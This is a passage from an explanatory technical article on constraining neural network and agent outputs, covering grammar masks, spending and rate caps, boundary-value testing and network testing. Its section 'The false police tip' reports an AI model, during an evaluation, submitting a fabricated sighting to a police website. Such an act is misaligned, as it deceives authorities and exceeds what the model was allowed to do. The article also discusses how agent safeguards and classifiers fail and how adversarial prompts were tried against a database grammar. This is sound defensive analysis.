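The second factor is usually impractical to calculate, so the software estimates it from earlier samples. It begins by assuming that the factor is 1 for every permitted token, which is equivalent to ordinary masking. After it draws "San" and finds that only 1% of the probability that follows is on valid continuations, it lowers the weight of "San" from 0.9 to 0.009. The next sample then has only an 8% chance of being "Sandown". *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) notes that this method approaches the correct distribution only in the limit of many samples. It also cites a second approach, by Gonzalez and colleagues, that repeatedly revises a valid draft.

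Both need repeated sampling for each prompt, so they are poorly suited to services that must return a single answer quickly. *GrammarRL* (2026) does the sampling during training instead. The model generates practice answers with the mask on and receives a reward for each complete answer, so it can learn to avoid beginnings that lead to poor valid endings. This is similar to training a robot with its safety filter on.

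GRID does not correct the distortion, and Arjmandi measured how often the queries returned the right results rather than the distortion itself. Masking raised the share of correct results from 16% to 29% for a model with 0.5 billion weights, tested on 100 questions, and from 52.9% to 53.7% for the 7-billion model, tested on the full 1,034. The small model made many syntax errors, which the mask prevents, and the larger one made few. These figures combine the benefit of valid syntax with the harm from distortion, so they don't show how large the distortion was.

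### Do format limits harm reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a strict JSON mode, a request in the prompt to follow a format, and a two-step method in which the model answers in ordinary language and then converts the answer. They found that strict formats can lower performance on reasoning tasks. The two-step method scored almost the same as answering only in ordinary language. But on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis problems with a fixed list of answers, JSON mode made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash much more accurate.

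Will Kurt, who works for the company behind Outlines, replied that the declines came from poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, on three of the reasoning tasks, using Kurt's prompts. In the first task, the model joins the last letters of several names. In the second, it tracks objects as people swap them. The third, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems.

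| Task | No engine | Outlines | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 50.7% | 53.3% | 52.0% | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| Swapped objects | 52.6% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 83.7% | 83.8% |

No engine lowered the score on any task. Gains on the first task ranged from 0.5 to 3.3 points even though all the engines enforced the same format, so the format alone can't explain the gains. Geng and colleagues suggest that Guidance benefits from correcting how text is split into tokens at the end of the prompt.

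The schema in these tests had a "reasoning" field followed by an "answer" field, so the model could work through the problem before it answered. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) show in *CRANE* that a grammar that permits only final answers reduces what a model can work out, because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token and intermediate steps give it more tokens to compute with. They also prove that adding suitable rules to the grammar always preserves the model's reasoning ability. Their method, which leaves room for reasoning and constrains the final answer, scored up to 10 percentage points higher than both ordinary constrained decoding and unconstrained decoding on GSM-symbolic, a set of mathematics problems, and FOLIO, a set of logic problems.

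The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. A schema that requires the answer first, or allows only the answer, is likely to hurt performance on problems that take several steps, while one that leaves room for reasoning probably does little harm and may help. Much current software provides this room by giving the model separate channels for reasoning and output, and the engine of Li and colleagues can apply a different grammar to each. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes that the model first write an unconstrained draft and then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view.

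A more specific grammar can also help with tasks that involve little reasoning. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on about 100 instructions, each with its own schema. The models did best with a grammar made from the schema, second best with a general JSON grammar, and worst without a grammar.

Even a well-designed format can turn a harmless mistake into a serious one. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the right answer is 89000 and the model is about to write "89,000", which a person would understand. The JSON grammar forbids the comma, and the model, now in an unfamiliar position, writes 890000, which is valid JSON but ten times too large.

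### Limits on an agent's actions

An agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools, such as a database, a web browser or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and arguments, usually in JSON. Li and colleagues' engine allows free text until the model produces a marker that opens a call to a particular tool, then applies that tool's schema until the call is complete.

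Li and colleagues tested this on a public set of tool-use tasks.

| Model | Valid calls, no mask | Valid calls, mask | Correct calls, no mask | Correct calls, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 100% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 100% | 33% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 100% | 59% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% | 100% | 46% | 86% |

The mask helped every model, and the 3-billion-parameter model with the mask beat the 70-billion-parameter model without it. But between 14% and 67% of the calls were still wrong. Tests of such systems therefore need to score form and content separately. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) does this by checking whether an output fits its schema and whether each value is correct.

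Valid form is only one of the limits an agent needs. The table gives examples for an agent that buys office supplies.

| Limit | Example | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Argument range | No payment above $50 | The call |
| Permitted tools | May read the stock database but not change it | The call and the agent's role |
| Spending cap | No more than $200 a day | All of today's payments |
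| Rate cap | No more than 10 calls an hour | The times of recent calls |

A grammar can enforce the first two. Arjmandi's engine removes forbidden commands from the grammar for each role, so an agent that may only read a database cannot write "insert", "update" or "delete" as a command. It also limits the tables the agent can name. An automated search tried 58 times to spell forbidden commands or names and failed each time. No forbidden word appeared in a further test with 12 prompts designed to make the model break the rules.

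However, a mask must permit or block each token before the later ones are generated. A database query lists its columns before its tables. If an agent may see the "name" column in one table but not in another, the mask must permit or block "name" before the query specifies the table. Arjmandi proves that no left-to-right mask based on this kind of grammar can enforce such a rule. A second program has to check the finished query before the database runs it.

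This program is a gate, and its fallback can be to have the model try again. When Arjmandi's checker found a violation, it sent the model a description of the problem and prompted it to write a new query. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of queries that ran rose from 91.3% to 94.5%. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did not improve, because it replaced its mistakes with different ones.

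Spending and rate caps also belong in a separate program, since they depend on earlier calls. If each payment is limited to $50 but there is no daily cap, an agent can spend $5,000 in 100 permitted payments. With a daily cap of $200, the program allows four $50 payments and rejects the fifth.

The program has to check the total and add the new payment to it in one step. Suppose two copies of the agent share the cap and have together spent $170. If both propose a $30 payment at the same moment and the program checks each against $170, it approves both and the total reaches $230. The agent must also be unable to edit the total.

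A gate usually suits tool calls better than a clamp. If an agent with a $50 limit proposes an $80 payment, a clamp would send $50, and the supplier would receive a partial payment that nobody intended. For a quantity of medicine or a date, the nearest permitted value may also be useless or harmful.

Many of these limits are most reliable when enforced by the service that carries out the action. A read-only database account rejects a "delete" command from any source, including a program that bypasses the mask by mistake. A payment card with a $200 limit works the same way.

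### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the message: "I may have information regarding this case." The model also wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank.

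The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four types of unintended action and describes the impact of the known cases as minimal.

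The tip was well formed, and the website accepted it. A schema for the form would presumably have accepted it too, since a message field permits any text and an anonymous tip line permits a blank name. This was an in-range error, which a grammar can't catch because it can't check whether the writer saw someone near a crime scene. A rate cap wouldn't have helped either, because a single submission was enough.

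The software could have prevented this by blocking all form submissions, or by permitting them only on test websites that Anthropic controlled. Either rule is simple to enforce and doesn't require anyone to judge what the message means. But either would also have prevented the model from carrying out many ordinary tasks on real web pages, which was the purpose of the exercise. Prokerala reports that Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access during testing.

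### Why a learned classifier is not a hard limit

A company can also train a second network, a classifier, to estimate how likely each proposed action is to be harmful. The software blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that can block certain actions during tests before the tool call runs. A classifier might have recognised the police tip as a problem, which no range check could do.

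But the classifier's score is itself the raw output of a neural network. A clamp can be proven to work for any network weights and inputs. No such proof exists for a classifier, because whether it blocks an action depends on its weights and on how closely the action resembles its training data. Every action that scores above the threshold is blocked, but a harmful action is not guaranteed to score that high.

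Suppose a classifier misses each harmful action independently with a probability of 1%. Over 100 harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A lower blocking threshold would catch more of them, but it would also block more harmless actions. If the classifier blocks 1% of harmless actions and the agent attempts 100,000 of them, it blocks 1,000.

The software can combine a classifier with a hard rule. For instance, it could hold every form meant for an outside website until a person approves it, and use the classifier only to decide which forms the person reviews first. A harmful form with a low suspicion score might then be reviewed later, but it still wouldn't be sent without approval.

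## How is a limiter tested at its boundaries?

A simple limiter is only a few lines of code, but one wrong sign can disable a limit. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for a software-testing qualification, lists the typical mistakes: setting a boundary too high, setting it too low, or leaving it out. Boundary-value testing places tests where these mistakes have an effect.

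### Choosing the test values

A tester first divides the possible inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups of values that the software should treat the same way. A limiter with a range of −10 to 10 and a resolution of 0.1 has three classes: −10.1 and below, −10.0 to 10.0, and 10.1 and above. One test per class catches a defect that affects the whole class, but it can miss a misplaced boundary, which affects only the values near it. If a gate's upper limit is 10.5 by mistake, the gate handles 0 and 500 correctly and fails only from 10.1 to 10.5.

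Two-value testing uses the values on either side of each boundary. Three-value testing adds the next value in each direction. Neate's *Boundary Value Analysis* describes robust boundary testing, which uses each limit, the values just inside and just outside it, and one typical value.

| Method | Test values for the range −10 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Two-value | −10.1, −10.0, 10.0, 10.1 |
| Three-value | −10.2, −10.1, −10.0, −9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 |
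| Robust | −10.1, −10.0, −9.9, a typical value, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 |

ISTQB gives an example of a mistake that two-value tests miss. A programmer who should write "y ≤ 10" writes "y = 10". The program still accepts 10.0 and rejects 10.1, so it passes both tests. The longer lists also include 9.9, which the program wrongly rejects.

In *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, Hamburg and Roman (2025) examined a check that a login name has at least six characters. They counted two correct ways to write the check and ten ways to get the comparison sign wrong. Two-value testing catches eight of the ten errors, and three-value testing catches all of them.

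ISTQB measures coverage as the share of the chosen values that the tests have used, so full coverage means only that the tester tried every chosen value. The international standard for test techniques, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), also includes a coverage measure for boundary-value analysis.

For a limiter with n separate outputs, robust testing varies one output at a time and keeps the others at typical values, which takes 6n + 1 tests. Six outputs need 37 tests, while testing every combination of seven values per output would take 7⁶ = 117,649. Robust testing relies on the assumption that failures rarely need two extreme values at once. This is reasonable for a clamp that treats each output separately, but not for limits that apply to several outputs together. Suppose two pumps each have a range of 0 to 7 kilowatts, a typical load of 2 and a shared limit of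 10. The highest total in the 13 tests is 7.1 + 2 = 9.1 kilowatts, so they would all pass even if the programmer had forgotten the shared limit.

### A full test table

The table below covers a clamp and a gate whose fallback is 0. The specification has to define how NaN is handled, and here both limiters send the fallback.

| Raw output | Reason for the test | Clamp should send | Gate should send |
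|---|---|---|---|
| −infinity | Overflow | −10 | 0 |
| −5,000 | Far below the range | −10 | 0 |
| −10.2 | Second value outside | −10 | 0 |
| −10.1 | First value outside | −10 | 0 |
| −10.0 | Lower limit | −10 | −10 |
| −9.9 | First value inside | −9.9 | −9.9 |
| 4.7 | Typical value | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 9.9 | First value inside | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 10.0 | Upper limit | 10 | 10 |
| 10.1 | First value outside | 10 | 0 |
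| 10.2 | Second value outside | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | Far above the range | 10 | 0 |
| +infinity | Overflow | 10 | 0 |
| NaN | Meaningless result | 0 | 0 |

The typical value is 4.7 rather than 0 because the gate's fallback is 0. A gate that wrongly rejected 0 would still send 0, and the test would pass.

The 9.9 test matters for the clamp as well as the gate. Suppose the clamp's code reads "if y is above 9.5, send 10". It gives the right result for 10.0 and 10.1, so testing only those two values would miss the mistake. Testing 9.9 would catch it, because the code sends 10 instead of 9.9.

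### Why testers inject the values

A tester can't rely on the network to produce these numbers. Suppose its raw output leaves the permitted range once in 100,000 runs. In 10,000 test runs, the chance of seeing this even once is about 10%, and the output would probably not be 10.0 or 10.1. The tests could therefore pass even if the limiter were missing.

Testers disconnect the network and feed test values straight into the limiter, much as NASA injected hardovers into its F-15 simulations. If the limit is built into the network's last layer, they feed the values into that layer. Testers derive these tests from the limiter's specification alone, so they need new expected results only when the limits change.

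The tester should also repeat part of the table on the assembled system, with a small program that sends chosen numbers in place of the network. This checks that the device receives the limiter's output. A wiring or configuration mistake could send the raw output past the limiter even if the limiter itself works correctly.

### When a wrong comparison sign matters

Mistaking "greater than" for "greater than or equal to" is a classic boundary error. In a plain clamp it has no effect.

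| Rule for a value that is too high | Clamp sends for 10.0 | Gate sends for 10.0 |
|---|---|---|
| y > 10 | 10 | 10 |
| y ≥ 10 | 10 | 0 |

The clamp leaves an input of 10.0 unchanged under the first rule and replaces it with the limit, which is also 10, under the second. Because the clamp's output is continuous at the limit, both versions give the same output for every input. The gate's output jumps from 10 to 0 at the limit, so the rule determines whether an input of 10.0 produces 10 or 0.

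Hamburg and Roman describe a similar case, in which a bank charges 1% of each trade but at least €1, which in effect clamps the fee from below. At €100.00 and €100.01 the fee rounds to €1.00 under either rule, so the usual boundary tests can't show which rule the program applied. They recommend testing at €99.49 and €100.50 instead, the nearest amounts at which the two rules give different fees. The test at €100.50 catches a program that wrongly switches rules at €101.

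The same problem arises when a device accepts only whole numbers. If someone sets a clamp's upper limit to 11 instead of 10, raw outputs of 10.1 and 10.2 both reach the device as 10, and the mistake shows up only with a larger value, such as 10.6, which rounds to 11.

The comparison sign can also matter when a clamp does more than limit the value. Suppose the clamp also counts how long the command has been at the limit and then switches control to a fallback. If it counts commands of exactly 10, a network that correctly holds a valve fully open will lose control of it, which wouldn't happen if it counted only commands above 10. The specification has to state whether a command of exactly 10 counts, and the tester has to check the counter as well as the output.

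### NaN and swapped limits

Common clamp functions differ in how they handle NaN, according to their documentation. The table uses limits of −10 and 10, except for CUDA's function, which always clamps to [0, 1].

| Function | Result for NaN | Result if the limits are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, *torch.clamp* | NaN | Always the upper limit |
| NumPy, *clip* | NaN | Always the upper limit |
| Java, *Math.clamp* | NaN | Error |
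| Rust, *f64::clamp* | NaN | Program stops |
| C++, *std::clamp* | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| C, *fmin(fmax(y, −10), 10)* | −10 | Always the upper limit |
| CUDA, *__saturatef* | 0 | Limits are fixed |

C's *fmin* and *fmax* ignore a NaN and return the other number. With limits of −10 and 10, NaN becomes −10 if *fmax* is applied first and 10 if *fmin* is, so an arbitrary choice of order determines whether the output is full reverse or full forward. Scaling the range to 0 to 1 for CUDA's clamping function and then back again would turn every NaN into −10.

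A separate check for NaN before the clamp avoids these differences, but some compilers have a "fast math" setting that assumes NaN never occurs, so they can delete the check. The test therefore has to run on the final program, compiled with the settings it will have in use.

Swapped limits, where the minimum is above the maximum, need their own test because the ordinary test table covers only correct limits. The safest response is probably an error at start-up, before the limiter has sent any commands. Stopping the program later may be worse than letting the limiter send a constant value, unless another component takes over.

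### Rounding and neighbouring numbers

Raw outputs can fall between tenths. If the upper limit is 10.0, a gate that rounds to the nearest tenth before checking accepts 10.04, while one that checks first rejects it. Both match a specification that mentions only tenths, so the engineer has to decide which order is correct.

Computers store most networks' outputs as floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. Just above 10, the gap is about 0.000001 in the common 32-bit format and 0.0625 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for neural networks. The closest possible test of the upper limit uses 10 and the numbers immediately below and above it in the limiter's format. In bfloat16, a test value of 10.1 rounds to 10.125.

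The number 10 is exact in all these formats, but many decimal limits are not. The 32-bit version of 0.1 is slightly larger than the 64-bit version. If a 32-bit clamp and a 64-bit gate behind it both have an upper limit of 0.1, the gate rejects every command that the clamp has lowered to the limit.

Rounding can also spoil the test. A script that starts at 0 and adds 0.1 a hundred times in 64-bit arithmetic ends at about 9.99999999999998. It never tests 10, so it would miss a gate that wrongly rejects 10. Testers should write out each boundary value directly.

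### Integer conversion and Ariane 501

Many devices take commands as integers. Suppose a program stores commands in tenths as 16-bit integers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767. A raw output of 5,000 becomes 50,000 tenths, which doesn't fit. On a system where such numbers wrap around, it becomes −15,536. If the clamp comes after the conversion, it raises this value to −100 tenths, and the device receives −10 instead of 10, a command that is in range but has the wrong sign.

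A test table that stopped at 1,000 would miss this overflow, since 10,000 tenths still fit in a signed 16-bit integer. A tester should also try raw outputs of 3,276.7 and 3,276.8, which lie on either side of the format's upper limit. Clamping before the conversion prevents the overflow. Some conversions also drop the fraction, so a gate placed after the conversion would accept 10.9 as 10.

An unprotected conversion destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, Flight 501, on 4 June 1996. About 30 seconds after lift-off, software in the unit that measured the rocket's motion tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number was too large, so the conversion caused an error and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic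 data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extremes. The rocket turned sharply, broke up and self-destructed.

The software came from Ariane 4, where the number had stayed small because the rocket's initial path was slower. Its engineers had identified seven conversions that could fail this way but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's expected flight path. A test had to go beyond Ariane 4's range to reveal the fault, and 32,768, the first value that doesn't fit, would have been enough.

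A clamp at 32,767 before the conversion would have prevented the error. The clamped value would have been wrong, but probably harmless, because the calculation that used it had no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5.

### Wrong units

A test table of plain numbers can't reveal a mistake in units. Suppose the limits are −10 and 10 degrees, but the network and the device both work in radians. A raw output of 0.5 radians is about 29 degrees, but the limiter passes it because 0.5 lies between −10 and 10. Every row of the table still gives the expected result. To find the mistake, the tester has to inject a value into the assembled system and measure how far the device moves.

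### Limiters with memory

The correct output of a rate limiter depends on what it sent before, so each test has to be a sequence. If a limiter allows a change of 2 per second, updates once a second and last sent 5, its boundary tests are 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 going up and 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 going down. A further test should combine the rate limit with the range limit. If the maximum is 10, the limiter last sent 9 and the network outputs 12, the limiter should send 10, although the rate limit alone would allow 11.

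The most dangerous mistakes probably involve the stored value and the clock. In the table, the limiter is meant to hold its last output when it receives NaN or an invalid time.

| Situation | Result of a typical mistake | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| First sample: the device is at 8 and the network requests 8 | The software assumes a previous output of 0 and sends 2 | 8 |
| Reset: the network's last output was 8, the fallback has since moved the device to −5, and the network requests 9 | The limiter compares 9 with 8 and sends 9, a jump of 14 | −3 |
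| The requests are 5, NaN and 5 | The limiter stores NaN, and every later output is NaN | 5 each time |
| Missed samples: the last output was −10, and a request for 10 arrives 10 seconds later | The formula allows a change of 20, so the limiter sends 10 at once | −8, if the specification counts a gap as at most 1 second |
| The software now updates every 0.5 seconds | The limiter still allows 2 per update, or 4 per second | A change of at most 1 per update |
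| The clock goes back 1 second after an output of 5 | The lower bound becomes 7 and the upper bound 3, so the limits have swapped | 5 |

In the first situation, a correct request was already within every limit, and the limiter itself caused the sudden movement.

Limiters that switch between states need another kind of test. ISTQB recommends making a table of the system's states and the events that move it between them. Suppose a limiter has normal, limiting and fallback states, and switches to fallback after three excessive requests in a row. Three such requests take it through all the states, but they don't test whether the count returns to zero after a normal request, or whether an operator can switch the network back on.

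ISTQB distinguishes between visiting every state, testing every valid transition, and also attempting the invalid ones. For safety-critical software, it recommends all three as a minimum, with only one invalid transition per test so that one defect can't hide another. For example, an operator's reset during limiting is an invalid transition if the specification says that it must not clear the count.

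A tester should run a limiter through many cycles of activation and reset and check the total change against a fixed limit. In the Boeing 737 MAX's original MCAS, each activation and reset worked as designed, but repeating them was dangerous. Testing a single cycle would not necessarily have exposed the fault.

### Boundary tests for an agent's tools

The same method works for the arguments of an agent's tool calls. For an agent that may pay at most $50, a tester would send payments of $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01 directly to the gate. The tester would also try amounts around zero, because a check that tests only the upper limit would accept a payment of −$500. If the program then adds −$500 to the day's total, the agent can spend an extra $500 before reaching its daily cap.

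Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a way to measure how many of these limits a set of tests has reached:

boundary coverage = (boundaries tested) / (all boundaries)

A boundary is a tool's parameter together with the smallest and largest values it may take. It counts as tested if the agent has called the tool at least once with a value within a chosen tolerance of a limit. If an agent's tools have 10 such parameters and the recorded calls tested 4 of them, coverage is 40%. The software can calculate this from records of earlier runs, without running the agent again.

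The measure is useful for finding parameters that nobody has tested, but a high score is weak evidence that the limits work. With a tolerance of $1, a payment of $49.50 counts as a test of the $50 limit, although a gate with a $60 limit would also allow it. The definition also groups the minimum and maximum together and doesn't clearly require testing both. The score depends on what the agent requested, not on whether the gate responded correctly. A well-behaved agent might never request $50.01, so the tester still has to inject that call.

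Bhardwaj combines boundary coverage with four other measures, such as the share of tools used, by taking their geometric mean. If boundary coverage is 10% and the other four are 100%, the combined score is still 63%, so the separate figures are more informative. His experiments consisted of 7,605 runs with five models, but he reports no boundary-coverage scores from them, so it is unclear whether higher boundary coverage leads testers to find more faults.

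Testing the gate takes far fewer runs than testing the agent. A gate without memory always gives the same answer for a given value, so one run per value is enough. An agent's behaviour varies between runs, and Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in its success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario.

### Tests written by language models

Language models can quickly write boundary tests that are tedious to write by hand when there are hundreds of parameters. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) checked how well such tests cover the boundaries. They had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. This produced 14,320 test files, of which about 72% were usable.

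The usable tests covered both values of true-or-false inputs more than 93% of the time. They covered negative numbers in only 24% of the cases where they applied, missing values in 35% and empty inputs in 39%.

Some functions, like a limiter, compare an input with a fixed number. The table shows how often tests of these functions included values below, at and above that number. The first three columns of figures show results from a plain request for tests. For the last column, the model planned its tests, then revised them after seeing which deliberately introduced mistakes they had missed.

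| Model | Below | At | Above | At, with planning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 46% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 65% | 50% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 60% | 20% | 40% | 100% |

When given a plain request, the models most often left out the exact limit, the value that distinguishes "greater than" from "greater than or equal to" in a gate. Shi and colleagues describe coverage of such limits as close to the maximum across all models and methods, but their figures support this for only some methods. Each percentage is probably based on few cases, because negative, missing and empty inputs made up three quarters of the boundaries in the study. Shi and colleagues also couldn't determine the values of 29% of the test inputs, so true coverage may be higher.

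The tests were weakest on code that handles errors. When Shi and colleagues removed the contents of an error handler, the tests detected the change only about 10% of the time. This is a concern for gates because their fallback is often in error-handling code.

Another 623 test files failed because they expected a different result from the one the existing code gave, which the study treated as correct. That is a sensible way to compare models, but the expected results in a limiter's tests need to come from the specification. Otherwise, the tests may confirm a mistake already in the code.

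Asking a language model explicitly for boundary values doesn't necessarily produce better tests. Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs*, asked GPT-4o, a model since superseded, for inputs to eight small C and C++ programs. They introduced 207 faults into the programs, including wrong comparison signs and off-by-one numbers. Averaged over the programs, 50 inputs requested as boundary values detected 78% of the faults, 50 general inputs from the model detected 82%, and 50 random inputs detected 48%. The general inputs already included some boundary values, and the boundary inputs missed others.

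On an aircraft collision-avoidance program with 12 input variables, the boundary inputs detected only 34% of the faults. Klee, a tool that analyses the paths through a program, detected all of them with 1,290 test inputs. But Klee did worse than GPT-4o on some of the numerical programs, and it detected an average of 76% of the faults across all eight programs.

Guo and colleagues counted a fault as detected if it changed which branches of the program ran, even if the result was the same. An input of 10.0 therefore counts as detecting a wrong comparison sign in a clamp, although the sign doesn't change the clamp's output. The detection rates may therefore overstate how many faults an engineer would notice from the outputs.

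### Tests generated from a specification

If the specification is precise enough, software can derive the tests from it without a language model. Pinto, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *DSpec2Test*, built such a tool for Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each function must do. For whole numbers, the specification of a clamp would be:

- if y < −10, the result is −10
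- if −10 ≤ y ≤ 10, the result is y
- if y > 10, the result is 10

The tool splits the specification into cases like these, which serve as the equivalence classes. Within each case, it sets one variable at a time to an edge of its range. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then fills in the remaining inputs and the expected output. For the middle case, the tool would produce tests at −10 and 10. The tool doesn't use the existing code, so a mistake there can't affect the expected results.

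Pinto and colleagues compared the tool with Dafny's existing generator, which derives tests from the code. They used 17 programs and 131 versions with deliberate faults. The new tool detected 93.9% of the faults and the existing one 82.4%. Only the new tool detected 17 of the faults, and only the existing one detected two others, so running both gives slightly better results than either alone. The new tool took about 1.6 times as long and generated about four times as many tests, many of them redundant.

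The comparison doesn't show how much the boundary values contributed, since Pinto and colleagues did not report results for the new tool without them. Where the specification sets no bound, the tool uses −100 and 100 as extremes, so it would miss the integer overflow at 3,276.8. It also doesn't support functions that change stored data, so it can't test a rate limiter that keeps its previous output in memory. An engineer could rewrite the limiter to take its previous output as an input, but would then have to test separately that the surrounding program stores the right value.

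## What can tests and proofs show about the network behind the limiter?

A tester can read a limiter's boundaries from its specification. A network's behaviour also changes at boundaries, but training puts them wherever they help fit the data, and no specification lists them.

### Why edge tests miss faults inside the range

Take a small network whose input x runs from 0 to 1:

y = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x)

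When x is below 0.5, the first ReLU is zero and y = 2x. When x is above 0.5, the second is zero and y = 2 − 2x. The output therefore rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0. Suppose the output must not exceed 0.8.

| Input x | Reason for the test | Output y | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lower edge | 0 | Yes |
| 0.01 | Just inside | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.3 | Typical value | 0.6 | Yes |
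| 0.99 | Just inside | 0.02 | Yes |
| 1 | Upper edge | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Not a boundary test | 1 | No |

The first five tests pass, but the network's output exceeds the limit for every input between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights produce the peak at 0.5, and retraining can move it.

Random tests would soon find this fault, since one input in five triggers it. They do much worse when a network has many inputs. If a fault appears only when each of ten inputs is in a particular fifth of its range, it occupies 0.2¹⁰ of the input space, or about one ten-millionth. A million random tests would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

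Edge tests are still useful for the network's intended operating conditions, because those do come from a specification. For example, *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) cites American road-design guidelines that recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. A lane-keeping network for such roads should be tested on curves with a 47-foot radius, in the dimmest light it has to handle, and with both conditions at once. Combinations matter more here than for a clamp that treats each output separately, because a network mixes all its inputs.

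### Searching for pairs that the network treats differently

A tester can also search for the network's own boundaries. Riccio and Tonella introduced this approach with DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar inputs where the network handles one correctly and the other incorrectly. They call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours.

1. The software starts with an input that the network handles correctly and describes it by a few adjustable points. A handwritten digit becomes a set of curves, and a road becomes a smooth line through control points.
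2. It makes two copies and moves a point in one of them.
3. It runs the network on both copies and gives each a score, which is positive for correct behaviour and negative for a mistake. For a digit, the score is the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any other. For a car, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane.
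4. It multiplies the two scores. A negative product means that the pair straddles a boundary.
5. It favours pairs with a low product, pairs whose members are close together, and pairs unlike those it has already found. It then changes these pairs further and repeats the process.

Suppose two versions of a digit score 0.7 and 0.2, so the product is 0.14. A further change to the second version lowers its score to −0.1. The product is now negative, and the pair is on the frontier.

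The same search can look for breaches of an output limit if the score is the limit minus the output. In the small network above, inputs of 0.39 and 0.41 give outputs of 0.78 and 0.82. Their scores are 0.02 and −0.02, so the boundary lies between these inputs, at about 0.4.

Riccio and Tonella tested two digit classifiers that differed only in a training setting. One was 99.1% accurate and the other 84.3%. The researchers showed people 90 misclassified digits from each classifier's frontier. People still recognised 69 of the better classifier's 90 as the original digit, so most of these were real mistakes despite the network's high accuracy. They recognised even more of the weaker classifier's digits. Only one person judged each image, so the exact counts are uncertain.

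They also compared two lane-keeping networks in a driving simulator, one trained on a single wavy road and the other on 30 additional, more varied roads. The better-trained network's frontier consisted almost entirely of roads that broke the design guidelines, while the other's included many valid roads. This difference is useful to an engineer because leaving the lane is much less of a concern if it happens only on roads that nobody would build.

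The search covers only what the adjustable points can describe. The simulated roads were flat, with clear weather and no other traffic, so the search could not find a fault that appears only in fog. Each new road also needs a simulated drive, so the road search kept 12 pairs at a time for 100 rounds, compared with 100 pairs for 4,000 rounds in the digit search.

BayesWarp, a more recent tool presented in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026), changes images directly. It first locates the parts of an image that most influence the network's decision, then changes the brightness of only those parts. A statistical model predicts how much each possible change would shift the network's confidence from the original label to another, and how uncertain that prediction is. BayesWarp tries changes with a high predicted effect or high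 uncertainty, so it doesn't keep finding the same kind of failure. After a set number of attempts, it moves on to the next label.

Duan and colleagues tested six image classifiers, with 100 starting images per dataset and 10,000 changes per image. One version of BayesWarp found 15% to 132% more failures than the best earlier tool tested on the same network. It found at least one failure for every starting image on the four larger networks, and for just under half of the images on the two small digit classifiers.

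These figures need some caution because a failure here means only that the label changed, and no person checked whether the new label was wrong. Duan and colleagues used another neural network to score how similar each changed image was to its original. About 71% of the failures scored at least 0.8, where 1 is the highest score, and 7% scored below 0.6. The new label may therefore have been correct for some of the changed images.

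They also report that replacing the statistical model's choices with random ones cut the number of failures by 95%. But for all six networks, the random figure is 5% of the full tool's figure to the last digit given. Separate measurements would almost never match this closely, so the comparison is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

### Neuron boundary coverage

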